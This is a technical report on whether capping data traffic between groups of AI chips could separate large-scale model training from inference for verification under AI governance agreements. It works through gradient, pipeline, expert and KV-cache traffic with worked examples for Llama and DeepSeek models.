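# Does Communication Volume Separate Large-Scale AI Training from Inference?

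## The claim, and where communication is measured

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, using data. Its first and usually largest stage is pre-training, in which the model learns from a very large body of text or other material. Inference runs a finished model, with its weights fixed, to produce outputs. Both usually need several chips, because the weights of a large model don't fit in the memory of any single chip. Chips that share the work have to send data to one another.

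A common claim in AI governance is that training needs sustained, high-bandwidth communication among many chips, while inference needs far less. If so, capping the traffic between groups of chips could make large-scale training impractically slow while still letting a data centre serve users. An outside party could check such a cap without access to anyone's code or data. The defensible version of the claim is that large-scale pre-training sends far more data between complete copies of a model than inference does. The stronger version, that training always communicates more than inference, is false. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a prototype of the mechanism in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, and they too limit the claim mainly to pre-training that updates all of a model's weights.

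### Where the idea comes from

Regulators have a reason to single out training. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that new capabilities, and the risks that come with them, are likely to appear first in models trained with a great deal of computation. Cloud companies already record network use between their machines to keep their services running properly. Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs to show recognisable communication patterns in these records, but warned that customers could alter a workload to disguise it, probably with some loss of performance.

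A cap goes further than observation because it restricts what the hardware can do. When the US Department of Commerce tightened its export controls on AI chips in October 2023, it asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models, and suggested that such hardware might be exempt from the controls. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, describes one candidate, "bandwidth bottlenecking", which would allow fast communication only among a certain number of chips. The exporter could update that number later.

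Gabriel Kulp and colleagues proposed a more specific design in 2024, the "fixed set". A manufacturer would assemble chips into a pod, a group with fast links among its members and a severely limited link to everything outside. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, explain that each chip would be authorised in advance to connect only with others in its pod, and that the chips would test themselves for tampering and stop working if they detected it. Repairs are a weakness of the design, because operators of large clusters must often replace failed chips and a fixed set does not easily accept replacements. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, which would let a regulator raise or lower the number of chips that may connect.

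Both designs require chips with new features. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) instead puts the restriction in the networking equipment of existing data centres. A physical switch on each pod's outside link would permit either ordinary speed, such as 400 gigabits per second, or about 1 megabit per second, and inspectors and security cameras would confirm the switch's position. However, inspectors need access to the building, and a state that left the agreement could quickly undo the retrofit.

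Network taps, which copy the traffic on a link without interrupting it, are the main alternative to such interconnect limits. In the design that nacicankaya sets out in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, the tap logs time stamps, message headers and hashes (short fingerprints of the content). The operator keeps the content itself, and a verifier can later demand it and compare it with what the operator declared. An interconnect limit acts only on the amount and speed of traffic, so the operator can encrypt everything, but the limit cannot distinguish a training update from a video file of equal size, or one model from another. It works only if training and inference differ in volume, whereas a tap would remain useful if that difference shrank. Taps cost more as traffic rises, and nacicankaya estimates that they would add under 0.01% to a data centre's upfront cost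 on links to the outside world and 0.2 to 1.5% on internal links.

### How chips share the work

How engineers divide a model among chips determines what data the network must carry, as *The Life of a Token* (2026) explains. Four kinds of division matter here, and large clusters usually combine several.

Data parallelism trains several replicas of a model on different data. Each replica is a complete copy of the model, usually spread over several chips. After each step, the replicas combine their gradients, which are lists of weight corrections with one number for each weight.

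Tensor parallelism splits the arithmetic inside each layer across chips. Each chip holds a slice of the layer's weights and computes a partial result, and the chips must sum these results before the calculation can continue.

Pipeline parallelism places successive layers on different chips. Each chip passes activations to the next. Activations are the long lists of numbers that represent each token (a word or piece of a word) partway through the model. In training, gradients travel back along the same path.

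Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called "experts". Different chips hold different experts. At each mixture-of-experts layer, the chips send each token to its experts and then return the results. These two exchanges are equal in size, according to *Piper* (2026).

Much of this traffic is collective communication, in which many chips take part at once. The most important case is the all-reduce, which gives every chip the sum or average of all contributions. *Distributed Hybrid Parallelism for Large Language Models* (2026) divides it into a reduce-scatter, which leaves each chip with one finished slice of the sum, and an all-gather, which gives every chip all the slices. Pipeline traffic is simpler because one chip sends to just one other. In fully sharded data parallelism, a variant of data parallelism,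 no chip keeps all the weights. According to *ZipCCL* (2026), the chips gather the weights they need during both halves of a training step, so they exchange weights as well as gradients.

### One training step and one request

Suppose a cluster has two pods of four chips each, and each pod holds one replica of Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights in 32 layers. In each pod, one pair of chips shares the first 16 layers and the other pair shares the rest.

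A training step begins when each pod receives its own batch of text. In the forward pass, the first pair of chips performs two all-reduces in every layer and sends the activations to the second pair, which continues to the model's prediction. The backward pass runs in the opposite direction and computes how each weight contributed to the error, with two more all-reduces per layer and a transfer of gradients from the second pair to the first. Training software often recomputes activations to save memory, which adds another two all-reduces, for a total of six per layer. *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* (2024) and *RPEG* (2026) both give this count. Only text has crossed the edge of either pod until this point, when the replicas combine their gradients. At two bytes per number, 16 GB leaves each pod and 16 GB enters it, regardless of how many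 tokens the batch held.

Each inference request runs on only one of the two pods. The first phase, prefill, reads the whole prompt in a single pass, with two all-reduces per layer and one transfer of activations from the first pair of chips to the second. The chips store intermediate results for the tokens they have read in the KV cache and reuse them in the second phase, decode, which generates the answer one token at a time. Each new token needs its own pass through all 32 layers, with the same all-reduces and transfer, and the chips also gather their scores for the possible next tokens.

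*Characterizing Communication Patterns in Distributed Large Language Model Inference* (Xu, Kandadi Suresh and colleagues, 2025) profiles this model on this arrangement of four chips. For a 128-token prompt and a 128-token answer, its formulas give about 90 MB of traffic inside the pod. The text entering and leaving the pod totals 544 bytes, using Scher and Thiergart's generous allowance of 17 bits per token.

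| Transfer | In training | In inference | Link in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | A batch in, every step | Prompt in, answer out | Pod edge |
| Partial results within a layer | Six all-reduces per layer | Two per layer for the prompt, two more for each later token | Inside the pod |
| Activations between groups of layers | Forward, with gradients coming back | Forward only | Inside the pod |
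| Tokens to and from experts (mixture-of-experts models only) | Forward and backward passes | Forward pass only | Inside the pod |
| Weight gradients | Once per step | None | Pod edge |
| The model's weights | Loading at the start, saved copies during the run | Loading at the start | Pod edge |

### The boundary decides the answer

Within a replica, training and inference look much alike. A comparison of the formulas in *Demystifying the Communication Characteristics for Distributed Transformer Models* and in Xu and colleagues' paper indicates that tensor parallelism moves only about three times as much data per token in training as in inference, and that pipeline parallelism moves the same amount in both. The pipeline volumes match because training sends activations forward and gradients back across each division between chips, while the serving software that Xu and colleagues measured sends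 two sets of numbers forward. They add that communication takes a larger share of running time in inference, because decode produces one token at a time and leaves little computation to overlap with the transfers. Their tests used single requests and models of up to 13 billion weights, so they do not show how that share changes when a service handles many users at once.

How a model is divided among chips can affect internal traffic more than whether the chips are doing training or inference. By the same formulas, the request above would produce about 212 MB of internal traffic if all four chips shared every layer, and about 12.5 MB if each chip held eight successive layers. In both cases, 544 bytes of text would cross the pod edge.

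At the outer wall of the data centre the difference may even reverse. Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to exchange little with outside networks while it lasts, whereas an inference service receives prompts and returns answers all day. (A run spread over several sites would of course be another matter.)

The large gap in communication volume is at the edge of a replica, where gradients cross in training but only tokens need to cross in inference. Scher and Thiergart estimate that, for one large model, training sends roughly a million times as much data across that edge, before any effort to reduce the traffic. A cap can exploit this gap only if the pod is about as large as a replica. They suggest pods of 128 Nvidia H100 chips. Meta used that many for each replica during most of the pre-training of Llama 3.1 405B, and it is probably enough for efficient inference too.

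With a much smaller pod, a single replica has to span several pods. Activations then cross the capped links in both training and inference, so the cap slows inference too. Scher and Thiergart point out that this might be the aim of some agreements. They give the example of Llama 3.1 405B, which does not fit on a server of eight H100s at 16-bit precision and so would run very slowly on pods of four chips. With a much larger pod, several replicas fit inside and exchange gradients over the fast links, which the cap does not limit. Even a pod of the intended size can train a model small enough to fit within it, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge.

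### Peak rate, average rate and total volume

Any traffic figure also depends on the measurement period. The peak rate is the speed at the busiest instant, the average rate is the speed over a chosen window, and the total volume is the number of bytes sent over a whole period. Gradient exchange is inherently uneven. On Sarbakysh and Moskvin's two-server cluster, individual exchanges ran at close to the full speed of the link and finished within milliseconds, but the monitor took a reading every 15 seconds and its graph showed a flat line at around 2 GB per second.

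A training method can lower one of these quantities and leave another much as it was. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, DiLoCo, in which replicas train alone for many steps and then average their changes, cut the total about a hundredfold, from over 10 TB to roughly 100 GB. The recorded spikes were still around a tenth of the earlier continuous rate. Sending the same data more slowly lowers the peak but leaves the total unchanged. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore used two alarms, one for a rate above 1 megabyte per second and one for more than 2 GB in an hour, an average of about 0.56 megabytes per second. A hard cap on the rate limits the peak, the average and the total together. Scher and Thiergart suggest a cap of 1 megabit per second, an eighth of the first alarm's threshold, which would limit a pod to about 11 GB a day however its traffic is timed.

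Inference also involves one large burst of communication, because a pod must load the model before it can answer anything. Scher and Thiergart calculate that loading Llama 3.1 405B at 1 megabit per second would take about 75 days, so they would open the fast link at intervals, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest, among other remedies, first sending the weights to a server the verifier trusts, which would check them before passing them on. Loading moves data in only one direction, while exchanging gradients moves it in both, so measuring incoming and outgoing traffic separately gives a verifier another way to tell loading from training.

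## Calculated traffic for training and for inference

The estimate that training sends about a million times as much data across a replica's edge as inference comes from a worked example by Scher and Thiergart. They used Llama 3.1 405B and assumed pods the size of Meta's replicas. They compared how fast gradients must cross the pod's edge for training to keep the pace Meta achieved with how fast text must cross it to keep the same chips busy with inference. They chose assumptions to keep the training figure low and the inference figure high.

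### Llama 3.1 405B in pods of 128 chips

Meta published the inputs in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In the configuration that Scher and Thiergart use, 16,384 H100 chips held 128 replicas of the model. Each replica processed 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, or 131,072 tokens, and the whole cluster processed about 16.8 million. Each chip sustained about 400 trillion operations per second. At roughly six operations per weight per token, a step took about 6.2 seconds.

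The gradients for the model's 405 billion weights, at 16 bits each, total about 812 GB. That amount crosses the pod's edge in each direction every 6.2 seconds, an average of 131 GB per second each way.

For inference, Scher and Thiergart started from Meta's tests of the finished model on 16 chips, with prompts of 4,096 tokens and answers of 256. Prefill ran at about 5,000 tokens per second, which scales to 40,000 on 128 chips. The model's vocabulary has 128,000 entries, so each token can be identified with 17 bits, and the prompts entering the pod amount to 85 KB per second. Decode ran at about 1,000 tokens per second on 16 chips, which scales to 17 KB per second leaving the 128-chip pod. Scher and Thiergart used the higher figure, as though the pod did almost nothing but read prompts. Dividing 131 GB by 85 KB gives a ratio of about 1.5 million.

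During training, the pod takes in a calculated 278 KB of text per step, or 45 KB per second. This is about half the inference figure, so the volume of text flowing into a pod is weak evidence of whether the pod is training or running inference.

For ordinary training, 131 GB per second is a minimum. It assumes that each replica sends one full set of gradients to a central server and receives one full set of averages back. More often, the chips average the gradients among themselves in an all-reduce. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) shows that each participant must then receive almost two numbers per weight, although network equipment that does some of the adding can roughly halve this. Meta also exchanged its gradients at 32 bits per number instead of 16. If the updated weights travelled back at 16 bits, the all-reduce and the 32-bit gradients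 together would raise the training figure to around 390 GB per second each way.

### A general formula

The same reasoning works for other models. The general form below is an original derivation, not a published result, and it needs three quantities:

- F, the number of operations per second that the pod actually achieves
- P, the number of weights in the model
- B, the number of tokens that the pod processes in each training step

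Passing one token through a model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. In training, the backward pass adds about four more, for a total of about six. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive these proportions for a simplified model made only of large matrix multiplications, which also account for most of the computation in real language models.

A training step therefore lasts 6PB/F seconds. During that time the pod sends 2P bytes of gradients, at two bytes each, and receives the same amount. The number of weights cancels out:

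Training traffic, each way = 2P ÷ (6PB/F) = F/(3B) bytes per second

In prefill the pod reads F/(2P) tokens per second. At two bytes per token:

Inference traffic = F/P bytes per second

Ratio of training to inference = P/(3B)

For Llama 3.1 405B, F is about 5.1 × 10¹⁶. The formulas give 130 GB per second for training and 126 KB per second for inference, a ratio of about 1 million. Scher and Thiergart's ratio is higher mainly because the formula assumes that chips read prompts as efficiently as they train, whereas in Meta's 16-chip test each chip performed only about 250 trillion operations per second. The 126 KB per second is almost exactly the 1 megabit per second that Scher and Thiergart suggest as a cap, so a pod that read prompts as efficiently as the formula assumes would use the entire allowance.

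The ratio does not depend on F, because faster chips raise training and inference traffic by the same factor. However, a cap fixed in bytes per second would begin to slow inference as chips improved.

The ratio compares rates, and the gap in volume per token is three times as large because training takes three times as long per token as prefill. Training Llama 3.1 405B moves about 6.2 MB of gradients each way for every token a pod processes, whereas inference moves about two bytes.

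The gap grows with model size and shrinks as the batch per pod grows. In another stage of Meta's pre-training, 8,192 chips held 64 replicas, and each replica handled twice as many tokens per step, which halves the ratio to about 515,000. In the long-context stage, Meta trained on sequences of 131,072 tokens with only eight replicas of 2,048 chips each. Each replica handled about 2.1 million tokens per step, which lowers the ratio at the replica's edge to about 64,000.

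The batch per pod also depends on how many pods share the work. If only two pods divided Meta's total batch of 16.8 million tokens, each would process 8.4 million per step and the ratio would fall to about 16,000, but two pods would train a model of this size very slowly. Developers also can't usefully enlarge the total batch indefinitely, because beyond a "critical batch size", averaging over more tokens makes the gradient only slightly more accurate and largely wastes the extra computation.

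Model size and critical batch size both tend to grow with training computation. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph discuss a conjecture that the critical batch size of a conventional model grows with roughly the sixth root of training computation. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* fits a scaling law in which the best model size grows a little more slowly than the square root of training computation. If both relationships hold and the number of pods stays the same, the gap roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in training computation.

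These calculations assume that the replicas exchange full gradients at every step. Scher and Thiergart divide their training figure by 10,000 to allow for low-communication training, which would reduce the gap to a factor of about 150.

### Mixture-of-experts models and the DeepSeek-R1 estimate

DeepSeek-V3, a large open mixture-of-experts model, selects 8 of 256 routed experts for each token in each layer that has them. It is unclear whether P in the ratio should then count all the weights or only those a token uses.

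For a sparse model, P should be the total number of weights. If A is the number of weights each token uses, a training step lasts 6AB/F seconds and prefill reads F/(2A) tokens per second. The gradients still occupy 2P bytes, because a batch of many thousands of tokens will normally send some to every expert. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph likewise count the weights of all experts in this traffic. Training traffic becomes PF/(3AB) and inference traffic becomes F/A, so A cancels and their ratio is again P/(3B). However, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph think sparse models might be able to use larger batches efficiently, which would narrow the gap.

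Sparsity does not directly change the ratio, but it raises absolute traffic because a pod processes more tokens with the same amount of computation. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's model, running on 96 H100s, had a measured input rate of 52,300 prompt tokens per second for each eight-chip server. A pod of 128 H100s doing only prefill at this speed would take in about 1.7 MB per second. This is about 20 times the figure for Llama 3.1 405B and well above the cap that Scher and Thiergart derived from Llama, so a cap suited to one model may throttle another on the same chips.

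In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin made a separate estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights and shares DeepSeek-V3's architecture. Its gradients take up 1.342 TB at 16 bits each. They assumed a training step of 10 seconds and counted both sending and receiving, which gives 2.6 × 10¹¹ bytes per second, or roughly 10¹¹. For inference, they assumed a pod of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens per second at two bytes per token, which gives 1.4 MB per second, or roughly 10⁶ bytes per second. Training traffic is therefore about 100,000 times inference traffic, a much smaller ratio than for Llama.

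Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from inference. DeepSeek-R1's gradients average 134 GB per second in one direction, almost the same as Llama's, while its text traffic is 17 times as high. The assumed step time also matters. A pod that reads 720,000 tokens per second in prefill could train on about a third as many, or about 2.4 million in a 10-second step, which gives about 93,000 for P/(3B). But 128 such pods would have a combined batch of around 300 million tokens, far more than Meta used. A run with many pods would probably need shorter steps, so the estimate likely understates the gap for such a run.

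The assumed inference speed is also near the top of the measured range. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on B300* reports a peak of 15,868 tokens per second per chip on the B300, a recent Nvidia chip, and 1,779 when each user had to receive 50 tokens per second. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports a peak of 1,376 on the older H100, and 74 at the same speed per user. For a pod of 72 chips, these results correspond to between about 11 KB and 2.3 MB of traffic per second. Inference traffic can thus vary about two-hundredfold with the hardware and the speed required per user, but the gradient traffic that Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume is still tens of thousands of times the highest figure.

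### When activations cross the edge

The calculations so far assume that each pod holds a complete replica of the model. A developer could instead split one very large model across several pods with pipeline parallelism, so that activations and their gradients cross pod edges in place of weight gradients.

The amount depends on the model's width, d, which is how many numbers represent each token between layers. For every token, d numbers go forward across the edge and d gradients come back. Scher and Thiergart compare this with sending the token itself:

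Pipeline traffic ÷ token traffic = (d × 16 bits × 2) ÷ 17 bits

Llama 3.1 405B has a width d of 16,384, so the ratio is about 31,000. Scher and Thiergart claim only that the difference appears to be at least 1,000-fold. They add both directions together and assume that training and inference process tokens at the same speed. Counting one direction and allowing for slower token processing in training simplifies the ratio to d/3, or about 5,500 for Llama.

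The gap is narrower because the two methods send different data. Data parallelism sends Llama's weight gradients, which come to about 3.1 million numbers per token each way. Pipeline parallelism sends only 16,384 numbers per token each way, about 190 times fewer. This takes roughly 690 MB per second, compared with the 131 GB per second that gradients would need. A larger batch spreads the gradient traffic over more tokens but does not change the pipeline traffic per token.

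Width also grows more slowly than the number of weights. The table below applies both formulas to the three Llama 3 models, with B fixed at 131,072 tokens. In the last column, each pod holds a block of layers with as many weights as the model in that row.

| Model | Weights | Width (d) | Ratio when weight gradients cross, P/(3B) | Ratio when activations cross, d/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 4,096 | about 20,000 | about 1,400 |
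| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 8,192 | about 180,000 | about 2,700 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | 16,384 | about 1 million | about 5,500 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the first ratio grows about fiftyfold and the second only fourfold. Scher and Thiergart also worry that sparser architectures might let developers compress activations, or that a developer might deliberately build a deep, narrow model. They consider a hypothetical model that is 128 times as deep as Llama, has a width of only 5,000, and is spread over 128 pods. At their suggested cap, 12.5 tokens per second would cross the edge of a pod, which they think is far too slow for training a frontier model.

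Real pipelines would often send more traffic than these formulas give. A pod in the middle of the pipeline has neighbours on both sides, which doubles its traffic. Engineers also commonly give each stage several separate blocks of layers to reduce chips' idle time, as Meta did for Llama 3. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that this multiplies the number of crossings by about the number of blocks per stage.

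The narrow gap applies mainly to models much larger than a single pod can hold. The estimate of 690 MB per second is based on each pod holding as many weights as Llama 3.1 405B. If 128 pods shared that one model, with about one layer each, every pod would finish its part of the work on each token quickly and pass on activations about 128 times as fast. The traffic across one edge would reach about 88 GB per second, not far below the 131 GB for gradients. Spreading layers over many pods would therefore save little for a model that already fits in one pod.

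### What the calculations leave out

Scher and Thiergart regard the step from 16 chips to 128 as a major source of error, because larger pods can serve each user's request more efficiently and they found little public data about large inference clusters. However, Meta's speeds were higher than several others they had seen, which suited their aim of overstating inference traffic.

The hardware limits how large the error can be. An H100 can perform at most about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph. If 128 of them ran Llama 3.1 405B at that maximum, they would read about 316,000 tokens, or 670 KB, per second. The gap would still be a factor of close to 200,000. Text could arrive faster only if the service needed fewer operations per token, for instance because engineers had removed some of the weights or the chips reused the KV cache for prompts that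 many users share.

Loading the model is a much larger omission. It brings roughly as much data into the pod as one training step does, an amount that would take about 110 days to arrive as text at 85 KB per second. If an operator reloaded Llama 3.1 405B every 48 hours, the interval at which Scher and Thiergart would open the fast link, incoming traffic would average 4.7 MB per second and outgoing traffic would not change. Training traffic would then be about 28,000 times incoming inference traffic, down from 1.5 million times.

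Images and video are larger than text. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes up about 3.1 MB before compression, as much as 1.6 million tokens. Training Llama 3.1 405B would still send as much data as 42,000 such images every second, so images are unlikely to close the gap between the workloads. However, a cap set just above what text requires could make image or video generation impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting many pods to text and supervising the others more closely. Separate limits on incoming and outgoing data might also let a model accept images while producing only text.

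A more serious problem arises when the model is served across several pods. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 32 chips as the smallest unit for prefill but 320 for decode. In decode, reading weights from memory takes more time than the arithmetic, so DeepSeek placed only one expert on each chip to limit how much each chip must read. With pods of 128 chips, this decode unit would need at least three pods. Activations would cross between pods on their way to the experts and back at successive mixture-of-experts layers, whereas in a simple pipeline they cross each pod boundary only once per pass. Inference would then send far more data between pods than tokens alone, and the ratios above would no longer apply.

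DeepSeek later used a smaller decode unit of 144 chips, each generating 1,850 tokens per second, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). That unit is still slightly too large for a pod of 128. LMSYS ran both prefill and decode on 96 chips in total, so a pod of 128 can serve this model, though not in either of DeepSeek's arrangements. All three deployments used separate groups of chips for prefill and decode, so the KV cache had to pass from one group to the other. This transfer would also count as inter-pod traffic if the groups were in different pods.

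## Traffic in working training clusters and inference services

The calculated gap between training and inference, a factor of roughly a million, assumes that training replicas exchange full gradients at every step and that inference replicas exchange only text with the world outside their pod. Operators' accounts of working clusters support the first assumption. The second fails for a common way of serving large models, in which one group of machines processes the prompt and another generates the answer. If the two groups are in different pods, inference can send tens of gigabytes per second across the pod boundary, and the gap there can fall to less than a factor of ten.

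### Measurements from a training cluster

*SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a cluster of 800 H100 chips run by SAKURA internet, a Japanese hosting company. Each of its 100 servers has eight chips, and each chip has its own network port that can carry 50 GB per second in each direction. From December 2024 to March 2025, a single medical project used the cluster, first to continue pre-training two existing models of about 70 billion weights and then to fine-tune them.

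Konishi and colleagues report the peak network traffic of two jobs, averaged over about a minute. On the busiest server of a 64-server job, all eight ports carried about 22.6 GB per second, counting both directions. In a 32-server job, six ports carried about 18.9 GB per second and the other two about 8. The eight ports on the first job's server carried 181 GB per second in total. If that traffic was balanced, this server of eight chips sent about 90 GB per second, more than two-thirds of the 131 GB per second that the earlier calculation assigns to a whole pod of 128 chips.

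The two figures measure traffic across different edges. The port counters include everything that leaves a server, much of which goes to other servers holding parts of the same replica. Konishi and colleagues also profiled a benchmark run that trained a 175-billion-weight model, the size of GPT-3, on 32 servers. Each replica occupied eight servers and had 16 pipeline stages. The profiled chip spent 91.2% of its communication time passing activations and their gradients between stages, and only 3.8% combining weight gradients with other replicas. These are shares of time on one chip, possibly including time spent waiting, so they can't be converted directly into bytes. Even so, a meter at the edge of a server would probably record mostly traffic within replicas, which inference also produces.

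Computation and communication overlap for much of a training step. In the 32-server run, the chip spent 81.7% of each step computing, 16.4% communicating and 1.9% idle. Of the communication, 72.3% ran at the same time as computation. When the run grew to 64 servers in two pods, communication rose to 19.3% of the step, and the share of it that overlapped with computation fell to 67.2%.

Network counters capture this rhythm poorly. Konishi and colleagues warn that their 60-second readings smooth out bursts of less than a second and may understate the true peaks. Traffic at the switches was unsteady. In the few seconds around the 32-server job's peak, traffic between one pod's switches and its servers ranged from 254.5 to 626.9 GB per second, although a smaller job in the same pod contributed some of it. At the 64-server job's peak, the same switches recorded only 45.2 GB per second, less than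 the busiest server alone was sending and receiving. That server may have been in the other pod, for which no counters were available, or the reading may have fallen between bursts. One-minute averages are adequate for estimating total volume, but a verifier would need much finer readings to recognise training by its rhythm.

The cluster's job records also show why the claim must be limited to large-scale training. About 77% of jobs ran on a single server and so sent no gradients between servers. Jobs on 17 or more servers made up 3.3% of the total but used 73.3% of the chip time. Among jobs on 17 to 32 servers, the median job kept its chips busy 98.4% of the time, and 13.6% ran for more than a week, so heavy traffic from such jobs would be sustained.

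Training also sends data to storage. SAKURA internet designed its storage for training runs that save several terabytes of copies of a 70-billion-weight model every hour. Even 2 TB an hour averages about 0.56 GB per second, over 4,000 times the cap of 1 megabit per second that Scher and Thiergart suggest. These copies travel over a separate storage network, so an interconnect limit would have to cover that network too.

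### Gradient exchange among 100,000 chips

Meta's networks for training its Llama 4 models are more than a hundred times larger. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes communication software for clusters that fill several buildings. Meta matches each kind of parallelism to a level of the network. Tensor parallelism stays on the fastest links because chips must usually wait for its results. Pipeline and expert parallelism exchange medium-sized messages over longer distances. Data parallelism has the largest volumes, but most of its traffic can move while the chips compute. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports the same order for Llama 3, with data parallelism outermost.

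For Llama 4, Meta divided the cluster into groups of about 4,000 chips, and each group trained a full copy of the model. The groups combined their gradients through an all-reduce at the end of each step. If a server failed, its group dropped out while the others continued, and a repaired group joined later. The all-reduce ran between different parts of a building and between buildings, and network bandwidth limited its speed. As in the calculation, complete replicas in ordinary large-scale training exchange a full set of gradients at every step.

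The size of the groups matters for any cap because a pod of 128 chips would hold only about a thirtieth of a group. Within each group, Meta used fully sharded data parallelism, so chips exchanged weights as well as activations and gradients. With 128-chip pods, most of this traffic would pass between pods, so the estimate of 131 GB per second, which counts only one exchange of gradients per step, would be too low.

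Meta also added long-distance capacity. In the Llama 3 network, servers could together send seven times as much data as the links between large sections of a building could carry. Si and colleagues report that Meta reduced this ratio to 2.8 for Llama 4, and that the links between buildings have the same ratio. They give many results only relative to a baseline, so the paper confirms the pattern of communication but doesn't show how many bytes crossed each edge.

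Si and colleagues state that inference needs less network throughput than training. But inference needs very short delays, and one request can still involve several servers. Their software cut the delay in generating tokens with Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, by 15 to 80%, depending on how they distributed the model. Gains of that size would be impossible if communication between chips were a minor part of inference.

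### Serving one model across many servers

Mixture-of-experts models are the main reason that a single copy of a model may occupy many servers during inference. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, show how sending tokens to their experts and back limits the speed of decode. They consider a system in which each chip holds one expert and processes about 32 tokens at a time. Each token goes to eight routed experts and one shared expert. It consists of about 7,000 numbers, which take one byte each on the way out and two on the way back:

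Time for both exchanges = (1 + 2) bytes × 32 tokens × 9 experts × 7,000 ÷ 50 GB per second = about 121 microseconds

The system alternates between two batches so that one can communicate while the other computes. With computation fully hidden, a layer takes about 242 microseconds and the model's 61 layers take 14.76 milliseconds, so each user would receive at most 67 tokens per second. On links of 900 GB per second, the theoretical limit would be about 1,200. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* relays an actual speed of 20 to 22 tokens per second from DeepSeek's service, well below even the lower limit. *Rethinking LLM Inference Bottlenecks* (2025) concludes that designers of inference systems should now concentrate on fast interconnects and on balancing work among experts.

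The same numbers imply 189 KB of traffic per token per layer, or about 11.5 MB per token over 61 layers (original calculation). That is more than the 6.2 MB of gradients per token that a pod sends when training Llama 3.1 405B, although decode processes far fewer tokens per second. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* cites DeepSeek's figure of 14,800 output tokens per second for a server of eight H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. At 11.5 MB per token, each chip sends about 21 GB per second.

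Suppose DeepSeek's 144-chip decode unit were split evenly between two pods. If tokens were spread evenly across experts, half of the expert traffic would cross between the pods, about 770 GB per second each way. This is nearly six times the calculated gradient traffic for Llama. Software could reduce the traffic by sending only one copy of a token to the other pod when several of its experts are there, but probably not to anywhere near the volume of text.

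Some services spread the experts over fewer chips. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes serving DeepSeek-R1 on H20s, a less powerful Nvidia chip, with prefill on a single eight-chip server and decode on 16 chips. The engineers chose these small groups to meet their latency targets and to limit how much of the service a single fault can disrupt. They report 16,500 input and 5,700 output tokens per second per server. A more recent deployment, described in LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026), also spreads the experts over 16 chips for high-throughput decode. Both deployments fit easily inside a 128-chip pod, so expert parallelism alone does not necessarily make an interconnect limit unworkable.

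### Separate machines for prefill and decode

Large services now also commonly run prefill and decode on separate pools of machines, which operators can size and configure independently. Arithmetic limits the speed of prefill, whereas decode spends much of its time reading memory. When the same chips do both, a long prompt can delay other users' answers. Zhao and colleagues report that DeepSeek separates the two phases in production.

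When prefill and decode run on separate servers, the KV cache has to be sent between them. *Mooncake* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the system behind Kimi, the chatbot of the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A central scheduler chooses a prefill group and a decode server for each request. The prefill group first fetches any stored cache for text that the service has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. It then processes the new tokens and sends the cache to the decode server one layer at a time. Decode begins once the whole cache has arrived.

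Sending each layer as soon as it is ready hides most of the delay. It also spreads the traffic over all of prefill, so the flow is steadier than a gradient exchange at the end of a training step. *fabric-lib* (2025) describes a similar implementation, tested in production. Other software waits until prefill has finished and then moves the cache in one burst. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a transfer component for vLLM, a widely used serving program.

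AI agents make the transfers larger. An agent may call the model many times during a task, each time adding a little text to a long history. The prefill machines compute the cache only for the new text, but the decode machine needs the cache for the whole history. According to *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving*, both Mooncake and DeepSeek choose a decode machine by its current load and send it the full cache at every turn. Keeping each session on one decode machine avoids most of these full transfers, but in the paper's simulated replay, the machine no longer had the earlier cache in memory on 7.6% of turns.

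### How large the KV cache is

For each token, the cache contains two lists of numbers, called keys and values, in every layer. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers. *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026) gives it eight key-value heads, the parts of each layer that produce these lists, with 128 numbers per head. At 16 bits per number:

Cache per token = 2 × 126 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 516,096 bytes

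Zhao and colleagues publish the same figure. The rest of the example is this report's own arithmetic. In the earlier estimate, a pod of 128 H100s doing only prefill read 40,000 tokens per second. If the decode machines were in another pod, 20.6 GB of cache would leave the first pod each second, about 240,000 times the 85 KB per second for the text alone. Ordinary gradient exchange, at 131 GB per second, is only about six times the cache traffic.

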